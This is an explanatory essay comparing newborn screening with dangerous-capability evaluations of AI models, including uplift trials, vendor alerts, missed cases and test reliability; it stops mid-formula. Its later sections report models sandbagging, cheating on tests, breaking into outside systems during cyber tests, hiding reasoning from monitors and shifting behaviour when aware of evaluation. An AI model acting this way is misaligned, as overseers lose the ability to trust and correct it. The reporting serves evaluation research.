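A flag from an inexpensive screen only means that a baby or a model needs further testing, so both systems depend on a later test to show whether the flag was right. Newborn programmes usually have one, although for some diseases it can leave a child neither diagnosed nor cleared. AI developers have several partial tests but no agreement on which should be decisive.

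### Confirming a newborn's diagnosis

A confirmed diagnosis normally requires a new specimen, a different kind of test and an agreed definition of the disease.

The new specimen guards against mistakes about whose blood is on the card. If a nurse swapped two babies' cards, even an accurate retest of those cards would assign each baby's result to the other. The definitions reprinted by the National Academies therefore link the requirement for a new specimen to confirming the baby's identity as well as the disease. A new specimen also shows whether a marker that was high just after birth has returned to normal.

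A different kind of test guards against a marker that is misleading in a particular child. A healthy baby with naturally high immunoreactive trypsinogen, the first marker for cystic fibrosis, may well have a high reading again a week later. The sweat test avoids this problem because it measures the level of salt in sweat, which the disease itself changes.

The case definition states which findings a child must have to count as a case. Without one, two clinics could report different diagnoses from identical results, and nobody could compare predictive values between states. Definitions can change the figures a great deal, as happened with the "other" thyroid problems in New York's results.

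### Low enzyme readings in healthy children

Some screens measure how well an enzyme works. A few healthy children have low readings because of a *pseudodeficiency*, a gene variant that lowers the enzyme's measured activity without causing disease. This can happen because laboratories often test the enzyme on an artificial chemical, which the variant enzyme may break down poorly even if it breaks down the body's own substance well enough. An enzyme can also work poorly in blood but adequately in the tissues where it is needed.

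Doctors need a test that could give a different result, because the child's enzyme will read low in every new blood specimen. In metachromatic leukodystrophy, which destroys the insulation around nerves, they can look for the fats that build up when the enzyme really is failing. They can also sequence the gene and check whether the variant is one known to be harmless.

The size of the problem depends on who takes the test. Enzyme testing for carriers of Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system, worked very well among Ashkenazi Jews, few of whom have pseudodeficiency variants. It was less reliable in the general population.

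### Late-onset Pompe disease and inconclusive cystic fibrosis

In Pompe disease, the body cannot properly break down glycogen, a stored form of sugar, which builds up and damages the muscles. The infantile form enlarges the heart and, without treatment, usually kills within the first two years. The late-onset form weakens the limbs and the breathing muscles, and can begin in childhood or as late as a person's sixties. Babies with either form have low enzyme readings at birth.

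A heart examination soon identifies babies with the infantile form of Pompe disease. If a baby's heart is normal but a DNA test finds two disease-causing variants, the usual diagnosis is the late-onset form. The diagnosis is correct, but the child is well and may stay well for decades. Doctors cannot predict when muscle weakness will start, so they examine the child regularly and consider treatment when the muscles begin to show signs of damage.

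Such children make it hard to say how good a screen is. In an invented example, a state refers 100 babies for low enzyme readings. Five have the infantile form, 35 have the late-onset form, and 60 have a pseudodeficiency or only one faulty copy of the gene. The predictive value is 5 per cent if the state counts only babies who need treatment at once, and 40 per cent if it counts everyone with the disease.

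Cystic fibrosis has a category for babies whose test results are inconclusive. A sweat chloride level of 60 millimoles per litre or more indicates the disease, and a level below 30 makes it unlikely. If the level is in between, doctors diagnose the disease when the baby has two gene variants known to cause it. A baby with an intermediate level and fewer than two such variants goes into the inconclusive category, as does a baby with a level below 30 and two variants, at least one of which has unclear effects. American clinics call this category CFTR-related metabolic syndrome. Elsewhere it is called "cystic fibrosis screen positive, inconclusive diagnosis".

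These babies have already had the confirmatory tests, and repeating them straight away would probably not help, so clinics follow the babies for years. Some develop symptoms or a higher sweat test result and are diagnosed with cystic fibrosis, while others remain healthy. Queensland had 5 such babies in a year, compared with 13 confirmed cases.

### What would confirm a dangerous capability

AI companies have something like case definitions, but these rarely contain numbers. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that OpenAI tracks whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, while Anthropic asks whether they "significantly help" people to deploy weapons. Neither phrase specifies how much help is too much. The companies also use different tasks and scoring rules, so a model that tests positive at one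 company may test negative at another.

Uplift studies come closest to a diagnostic test because they measure what people actually achieve with a model. Researchers assign participants at random to work with or without the model and give both groups the same task. Ideally, the people who judge the results do not know who was in which group. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a third condition in which the model works alone, to show whether the human adds anything. They summarise the result as a ratio:

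uplift = performance with the model ÷ performance without it

A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. When success is rare, however, an infinite ratio could also mean that one participant got lucky.

Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a safe task that requires similar skills. This weakens the comparison with diagnostic testing, which examines the disease itself. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking whether results on the safe task predict results on other, similar tasks. Even then, somebody has to judge how similar the dangerous task is to the safe ones.

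The number of participants determines how small an effect a study can detect. Its *power* is the probability that it finds a statistically significant result when the model really has an effect of a given size. Power therefore does the same job as sensitivity in a screening test. If *p*₁ is the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

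*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

Here *a* is 1.645 if the researchers look only for an improvement and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The value of *b* is 1.28 for 90 per cent power and 1.645 for 95 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95 per cent, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Newborn programmes set low cut-offs for the same reason.

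### The largest laboratory trial

Active Site, a Massachusetts nonprofit, ran the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. Most earlier hands-on studies were brief or were pilots with ten or fewer participants.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They all took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results, for the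 internet-only group.

Participants worked alone on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a type used in gene therapy. The organisers gave participants goals but no instructions, and the list of available supplies included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group they came from.

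| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell task | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Completed the cell task, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) |

The main result, in the top row, shows no sign that AI helped. The AI group did better on the cell task, but the difference among all participants narrowly missed statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended regularly, and the AI group finished this task about six days sooner. AI users also generally got further through the work. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

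The trial was too small to show much about whether AI helped people complete the whole sequence. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With those rates, the formula above gives 72 people per group for a power of 90 per cent, close to the 75 they aimed for. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

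A negative result from such an insensitive test should not change anyone's mind very much. Suppose someone initially thought it equally likely that AI doubled the odds of success or had no effect. A non-significant result would occur 64 per cent of the time if AI doubled the odds and 95 per cent of the time if it had no effect, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 50 to about 40 per cent. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling than non-significance alone, because slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

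If the success rate without AI is 6.6 per cent, a trial with the recommended power of 95 per cent would need about this many people.

| Effect to detect | Success rate with AI | People in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fivefold | 33% | 45 |
| Threefold | 20% | 140 |
| Twofold | 13% | 440 |

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more precise estimate. The result suggests AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. Its result is consistent, though, with the faster progress on individual steps.

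Whether the trial "confirms" a dangerous capability therefore depends on the definition.

| Definition of dangerous uplift | Result of the trial |
| --- | --- |
| AI makes success at least five times as likely | Very probably not |
| AI makes success at least twice as likely | Unresolved |
| AI helps novices get further through the steps | Probably yes |

Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect that might matter for safety. By that standard the trial is a fairly convincing negative, but a government worried about twofold uplift would have to treat it as inconclusive.

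### Benchmark scores from the same generation

The models in the trial had done extremely well on written tests. One of them, OpenAI's o3, beat 94 per cent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* reports that o3 scored twice as well as experts on the text-only part of the same benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test. A first-stage screen based on these scores would have flagged o3.

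Novices also do much better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full capabilities.

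One explanation for the disappointing laboratory result is *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it let them watch somebody do the work. Inexperience with AI may also have mattered. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although neither uploading more images nor using AI more predicted success on the cell task.

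The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the DNA assembly task for a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection, which they could do entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces but only 12 of them completed the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main obstacle.

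But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks, they found that only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, which is 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of all 56. The higher figure may overstate how much the right choices helped, since people who made them could also have been better at laboratory work. Still, a good part of the failure came from choosing the wrong pieces or method, before manual skill mattered.

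Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial is quickly becoming outdated as evidence about current models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, although they do even better on written tests. SecureBio tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and it outscored every expert who had taken the virology test.

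Expert judgement is a poor substitute for a new trial. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the trial's result. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, with medians of 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did better at 8 and 16 per cent, but also expected AI to help far more than it did. The groups of forecasters were small, so the size of the gaps between them is uncertain, but Parry and colleagues consider the ranking robust. A company that asks virologists whether its model is dangerous may get a badly wrong answer.

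### Models that set off an alert

Google DeepMind has published the clearest record of which models were flagged and the verdicts that followed. Its alert thresholds are below the critical levels, so an alert followed by a negative verdict may be a timely warning rather than an error.

The first case concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (1 August 2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold in this area. The company had tested the model with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions marked by experts, and expert red-teaming. It said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and it released the model with extra safeguards in the meantime.

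Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated in November that further analysis had "confirmed that the CCL was not met" (CCL stands for critical capability level). Confirmation had taken less than four months, but the report does not explain what the analysis involved.

Google had also changed its case definition between August and November. The earlier critical level required significant help for a "low-resourced actor" that substantially increased the ability to cause mass casualties. The later one required help for "low to medium resourced actors" that led to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Outsiders cannot tell which wording the company applied to Deep Think.

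The change mattered for the next model. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory biology questions and about as well on the virology test, yet under the new framework it did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind said the new framework was better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, and red-teaming found that the model offered little beyond what was on the web. But a doctor who saw a similar marker level but a different result would want to know how much of the difference came from the new definition.

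The November report also used early results from the Active Site trial, which Google described as a useful signal. The trial was Google's only evidence from a physical laboratory, but its participants had used an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newborn programmes, by contrast, require a new specimen from the same baby.

The second case, cyberattacks, had a more informative follow-up. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the earlier Gemini 2.5 models, which put it above the alert threshold. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted them because they judged that it could probably have solved them properly. Google then tried 13 new challenges that required a complete attack in several stages, whereas the old ones tested single skills, such as exploiting a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the new challenges from start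 to finish, and Google concluded that it was below the critical level.

This is a reasonable equivalent of a diagnostic test, because the new challenges were closer to a real attack and could have produced a different result. However, the result was preliminary and based on only 13 challenges. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still have about a 5 per cent chance of failing all 13 in a random set. Google published the alert and the verdict together, so there is no way to tell how long the second test took.

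Google also found that two other models had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to set off this alert, and ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archived copy with commentary, records the same result for the later model. For several generations, these models have been flagged and watched, rather like a child with late-onset Pompe disease, but they are not yet dangerous by Google's definition.

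Google has a category for inconclusive results. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it says so and adds safeguards as if the model had. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) updated its framework page to add "tracked capability levels" in some areas. For weapons, the tracked level refers to "significant" harm and the critical level to "severe" harm. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the new version, objects that the company does not explain the difference. An explanation matters because the extra category is useful only if two assessors would put the same model in it.

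Outsiders confirmed part of Anthropic's warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model. In April 2026, the company restricted access to the model because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A single label such as "dangerous at hacking" would have hidden that difference.

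### Can several imperfect tests settle the matter?

Critics can fairly say that AI has no reference test, meaning one that everyone accepts as the standard for judging other tests. Even a single benchmark can have different versions. SecureBio used a 322-question version of the Virology Capabilities Test, while *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full set of 279 questions and gives results for only the 107 that do not need images. The Beam report also cautions that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

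Many of the other written tests no longer distinguish between strong models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have overtaken experts on most public multiple-choice benchmarks in this field and are approaching perfect scores. These tests can flag a model for further testing, but they can't confirm much about its dangerous capabilities.

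There is also no widely used standard for reporting the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose one for chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Companies following it would state, among other things, which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether they decided this in advance. That would provide much of a case definition. Google, for instance, could still have revised its critical level between August and November 2025, but readers would have known which result would have counted as positive under the old rule. McCaslin and colleagues note that their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly and still run a bad test.

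Medicine often manages without a single perfect test. Doctors diagnose cystic fibrosis from a combination of sweat tests, genetic tests and symptoms, any of which can mislead on its own. Similarly, METR considers randomised trials of AI perhaps "first among equals" but thinks policymakers should look at the whole range of evidence, partly because a trial may underestimate what people could do with more practice or better tools.

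Several weak tests can add up to strong evidence if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous, and three tests are all positive. Each positive result is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one. If the tests' errors are independent, the odds of danger rise 27-fold and the probability becomes 92 per cent. But if all three tests measure the same textbook knowledge, the second and third add no information and the probability is only 56 per cent.

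The laboratory trial adds a different kind of evidence, since its result can be negative when the written tests are positive. In 2025, the written scores pointed to danger, but the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. A company that has not decided beforehand how to weigh such a conflict can choose whichever result it prefers. Written tests cannot measure laboratory work, and the trial could not have reliably detected a small effect, so the more defensible reading is that mid-2025 models gave novices modest practical help.

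Trials are also too slow to repeat for every model. A team of four spent more than a year and $1.9 million setting up and running Active Site's trial, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. METR therefore suggests running a trial about every six months to check whether people are still interpreting benchmark scores correctly. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to estimate a formula that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run a new trial when the predicted uplift passed a set limit, with occasional spot checks.

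In newborn screening, a laboratory can relate marker levels to diagnoses because it has thousands of both. The proposed formula needs similar data, including a measured uplift for each of many models. Active Site's trial cannot provide this even for the models it used, because participants could switch freely between them and the result is a single figure for the whole group.

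## Missed cases and why they are hard to count

Diagnostic testing reveals a screen's false alarms but seldom its missed cases, because clinicians don't test babies who have passed. Within months, a programme can count the healthy babies it flagged. A baby whose disease it missed goes home with a normal result, and the records don't distinguish that baby from the healthy ones.

### What a programme's own records leave out

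In this invented example, a state screens 100,000 babies for a disease and flags 500. Diagnostic testing confirms the disease in 90 of them. Another ten babies have the disease but passed the screen, and nobody knows they have it.

| | In the records | In fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected babies flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Affected babies passed | 0 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90 of 90, or 100% | 90 of 100, or 90% |
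| Predictive value | 90 of 500, or 18% | 90 of 500, or 18% |

If the screen had missed 90 babies instead of ten, the records would look the same, but the sensitivity would be only 50 per cent. The predictive value would not change, because it depends only on flagged babies. New York's annual figures for referrals and confirmed cases are therefore enough to calculate a predictive value for each disease, but not a sensitivity.

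Statisticians call this problem *verification bias*. It arises whenever people who test positive are more likely to get the definitive test. This uneven testing is often justified because, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* points out, the definitive test may be too invasive or expensive to give to everyone.

Researchers sometimes use a weaker check for people who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the definitive X-ray test, and for the other 74 the researchers checked whether signs of a clot appeared later. Newborn screening depends on much the same check, since a programme assumes that a baby who passed is healthy unless someone reports otherwise.

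### How programmes hear about missed babies

A screening programme usually learns of a missed case when a child falls ill, a doctor makes the diagnosis, and somebody tells the programme. Any of these steps can fail. A mild case may go unrecognised for years, and a baby who dies without a diagnosis may never be counted. Patient registries help because a programme can compare them with its own list of positive results, but they too include only diagnosed patients.

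Hong Kong's programme for metabolic disorders relies on voluntary reports to learn of missed cases. According to *Expanded Newborn Screening for Inborn Errors of Metabolism in Hong Kong*, the programme learned of 16 in seven years. Thirteen were of citrullinaemia type II, which can damage the liver. A trial of a second-tier test found four of these children, but the other nine came to light only when they developed liver problems, and one had a liver transplant before being diagnosed. The other three children had congenital adrenal hyperplasia, and two of them had a salt-losing crisis, a dangerous complication, at one and seven months old. Both had a high result on the first test, but the second-tier test for that disorder wrongly cleared them.

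A programme may know of only a few missed cases because it misses few babies or because few of its misses are reported. *A 25-Year Retrospective on Bavaria’s Newborn Screening Programme* gives a total of 35 false negatives reported to the screening centre, but that number alone does not show which explanation is right.

For *Newborn Screening for Primary Congenital Hypothyroidism*, British researchers actively looked for missed cases by collecting reports from both laboratories and paediatricians for a year from July 2011. Of 813,087 babies screened, 432 had the thyroid disease, and 14 of those had passed the screen. That gives a sensitivity of about 97 per cent, whereas counting only the babies who screened positive would have implied 100 per cent.

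Even 14 missed cases may be an undercount. The study included 650 children, some of whom turned out to be healthy, and only 338 of them appeared in both the laboratories' and the doctors' reports. Doctors seem to have reported little more than half of the children whom the screen had flagged. If they reported missed cases at the same rate, there were about 26 misses and the sensitivity was 94 per cent. This is a rough guess, because doctors may be more likely to report a surprising diagnosis than a routine one.

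### A count of missed cystic fibrosis

The comparison of fixed and floating cut-offs in 13 state laboratories came from a larger effort to count missed cases of cystic fibrosis. For *Missed Cystic Fibrosis Newborn Screening Cases due to Immunoreactive Trypsinogen Levels*, Kharrazi, Sacramento and colleagues (2022) approached all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Twenty-two did not take part, for reasons including a lack of staff time and records that were inconsistent or no longer available. Of the 29 that sent data, 15 left out essential parts and one did not follow up missed cases well enough. The remaining 13 accounted for nearly half of US births.

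These states found 2,019 cases among more than 11 million babies and knew of 63 more that they had missed because immunoreactive trypsinogen (IRT) was below the cut-off. Two of the 63 had their blood sampled after six months of age, when IRT is no longer high. Excluding those two, the states missed 2.93 per cent of known cases.

Kharrazi and colleagues call this figure a minimum, since they allowed at least two years for misses to come to light and some take longer. It also covers only the first step of screening, because they grouped babies missed at a later step, such as DNA testing, with the detected cases. In California's records for 2007 to 2022, more than half of the misses occurred at the DNA stage, so the full miss rate could be well above 3 per cent.

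The children whom screening missed were diagnosed much later than those it found. In the 12 states with dates of diagnosis, 37 per cent of the missed children were more than 158 days old when diagnosed, compared with 4 per cent of the others.

A programme can also use a count like this to find out what to fix. Half of the missed babies had an IRT level of 39 nanograms per millilitre or less, which is roughly the 80th percentile for all newborns. A cut-off low enough to catch only the other half would send about a fifth of all babies for DNA testing. But the very low readings were more common among babies born on a Saturday, in the warmer half of the year, and in states whose laboratories could close for three days or more. Heat and delay break down IRT, so programmes might find some of these babies by transporting samples faster and keeping them cooler, without changing the cut-off. The states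 also missed 9.2 per cent of cases among Black babies, compared with 2.9 per cent among white babies.

Programmes do not agree on what counts as a missed case. In *Screening Pathways through China, the Asia Pacific Region, the World*, Heather, Byrnes and colleagues give the example of a baby who screens positive, has a normal sweat test and later proves to have cystic fibrosis. The laboratory flagged the baby correctly, but the programme did not diagnose the disease. It is also hard to decide whether to count a person with mild disease that appears late in life, because early detection might not have helped them. In *Cystic Fibrosis Cases Missed by Newborn Bloodspot Screening*, a European working group proposes separating failures of the testing method from failures before or after it, such as a lost sample. That would make countries easier to compare, since the two kinds of failure need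 different remedies.

### Models that pass

An AI developer or regulator that fully evaluates only flagged models has the same gap in its records, and is less likely than a newborn screening program to hear about the cases it missed. Parents of a baby whose condition was missed look for help when symptoms appear, but the person who discovers a released model's dangerous ability may be a criminal with reason to keep it secret. Even after an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether a model helped, or which one.

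Limited testing capacity makes missed cases more likely. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from rising computing costs and the pace of new releases, and warns that models with dangerous abilities could reach the public before anyone knows what they can do.

Anthropic missed a case while searching for past incidents, a different task from testing models for dangerous capabilities but one with a similar problem. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have had internet access. It found three cases in which a model had broken into a real outside system. But the scan had left out some transcripts that it should have included, much as a hospital might forget to prick a baby's heel.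 Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the omitted transcripts.

Anthropic then ran a two-stage screen on about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. In the second stage, Claude reviewed those and judged only the four known incidents to be serious. Finding all four is reassuring, but it is statistically compatible with a sensitivity as low as 40 per cent, and Claude did not review the other 472 million transcripts.

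### Testing a random sample of passes

The standard remedy is to give the definitive test to some of those who passed, chosen at random. If *n* is the number of misses in the sample and *s* is the share of passes sampled, then

estimated sensitivity = confirmed cases ÷ (confirmed cases + *n* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a regulator screens 100 models, flags 40 and confirms a dangerous capability in 30. It then fully evaluates 12 of the 60 that passed the screen. Since 12 is a fifth of 60, each dangerous model found in the sample counts as five when estimating how many of the 60 are dangerous.

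| Dangerous models in the sample of 12 | Estimated misses among all 60 | Estimated sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 5 | 86% |
| 2 | 10 | 75% |
| 3 | 15 | 67% |

The method's weakness is that one more or one fewer dangerous model in the sample changes the estimate so much. Finding none doesn't prove much either. If 11 of the 60 models were dangerous, a random sample of 12 would include none of them about 7 per cent of the time.

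Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same instability in medical research. In their invented cancer study, 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent. But only one in ten patients with normal scans had a biopsy, so those 5 cancers represent about 50 in the whole group, and the corrected sensitivity is 57 per cent. It would have been 77 per cent if the biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, and 87 per cent if they had found one. In a real study of cervical cancer that reported a sensitivity of 100 per cent, a single missed case would have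 reduced the figure to 70 per cent.

Randomly sampling newborns who passed the screen is close to useless because misses are so rare. In the example of 100,000 babies, a sample of 1,000 passes would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including any of the ten missed babies, and clinicians would have to take new specimens from 1,000 mostly healthy infants. Sampling works better for AI evaluators if dangerous capabilities are fairly common among the models they test, because a small sample then has a reasonable chance of finding a miss. They have few models to sample from, but several developers could pool their results.

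Evaluators could also give the definitive test more often to models that passed the screen near the cut-off than to other models that passed, provided they set the selection probabilities in advance and weight the results to match. The usual corrections assume that only the screening result influenced which models got the definitive test. If evaluators picked models that already looked suspicious for other reasons, they would overestimate the misses. A developer that chose its own sample would be tempted to pick models it expected to pass the definitive test.

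Two approaches come close to this remedy, but neither selects models at random. The six-month limit in Anthropic's 2024 policy could have shown how often its quick tests wrongly passed a model, and the spot checks that Vaccaro and colleagues propose could do the same for predictions of uplift.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took an easier approach with an automated monitor that looks for cheating by models during tests. It ran the monitor on examples of cheating that people had found, to estimate how many the monitor missed. The institute still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds, which is justified because the examples people notice are probably the more obvious ones.

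### Why a failed test proves less than a success

Sampling works only if the full evaluation can detect a dangerous model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can show what a model is able to do but not what it is unable to do. For example, a model that has the skill to break into a test system may still fail because of poor elicitation.

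One example is an old model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. In one set of tests, it exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of a common type. Researchers on another project then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It exploited 71 per cent of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The original 5 per cent was therefore a very poor measure of the model's limits.

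Even a success proves only that the model can do the test task, which may be easier than the real one.

In newborn screening, by contrast, doctors trust a negative result and doubt a positive one. In the example of 100,000 babies, 82 per cent of positive results are wrong. The screen misses a tenth of all cases, but the disease is so rare that only about 0.01 per cent of negative results are wrong.

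A model's failure on a test is stronger evidence of safety when a dangerous model would have been more likely to pass. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous before the test, and harmless models always fail. If the testers' methods bring out the dangerous ability in 95 per cent of models that have it, a failure lowers the chance of danger to 2 per cent. If they bring it out in only half, the chance is still 18 per cent. Testers rarely know which rate is closer to the truth.

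Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could, in principle, rule out misuse of an existing model. Evaluators would need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could ever do. They might manage this with advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training or the ability to train the model further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think that current evaluations fall well short of ruling out misuse. Evaluators also lose their advantage if somebody publishes or steals the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because attackers can then retrain the model too.

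So a failed test can be useful evidence about amateurs who use a model through a company's website for a few months, but it is much weaker evidence about a government with a stolen copy. Barnett and Thiergart do not think the argument works at all for a model that pursues harmful aims of its own, because such a model might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out.

### Models that recognise a test

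A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. According to a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AI Security Institute report, models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but there was no evidence at that point that they did so spontaneously (CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026).

That month, AISI also published the results of an exercise comparing ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team prepared a set of models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and another team tried to identify which ones. Methods that only observed a model's behaviour, and simple methods of examining its internal workings, could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from weak ones. Further training restored the hidden performance, but it also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so a tester who treated any improvement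 as proof of sandbagging would misclassify them.

That kind of false alarm matters less in a capability screen than in an inquiry into a model's honesty. If a little training gives a model a dangerous skill, an attacker who can train the model may be able to give it that skill too, whether or not the model was hiding anything. Such a false alarm matters more when users can reach the model only through a company's website and cannot retrain it.

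Testers can also look for signs of sandbagging in the reasoning that models write out, but this may become less useful. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. AISI did not measure how often models leave things out in ordinary use. In one pre-release test, a recent model considered in nearly every run whether it was being evaluated.

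A model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is checking. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and stating a false purpose made them worse.

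These were tests of safe behaviour rather than ability, but a similar misunderstanding could affect a capability test. A model might refuse a hacking exercise because it mistook it for a test of restraint, and the testers could record the refusal as a lack of skill. Reading transcripts of the failures would catch some of these cases.

Knowing how often models recognise tests is not enough to correct their scores. When Anthropic assessed its Claude Mythos 5.2 model, it found internal signs that awareness of the test had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, up from 36 per cent or less in three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) objects that the company said almost nothing about how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

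### How imperfect tests delay a warning

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a mathematical model of what happens when tests miss abilities while AI systems keep improving, described in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and aim each test at one level. In the model, an AI system always fails tests above its true level and sometimes fails tests below it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which the system has passed a test, so it can be too low but never too high.

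The quality of testing at each level is a detection rate, *k*. If *k* is the same at every level, the chance that the estimate is more than *d* units too low is

*e*^(−*kd*)

(ignoring the bottom of the scale), and on average the estimate is about 1 ÷ *k* units too low. If the true level is *y* and the danger threshold is *T*, the chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is

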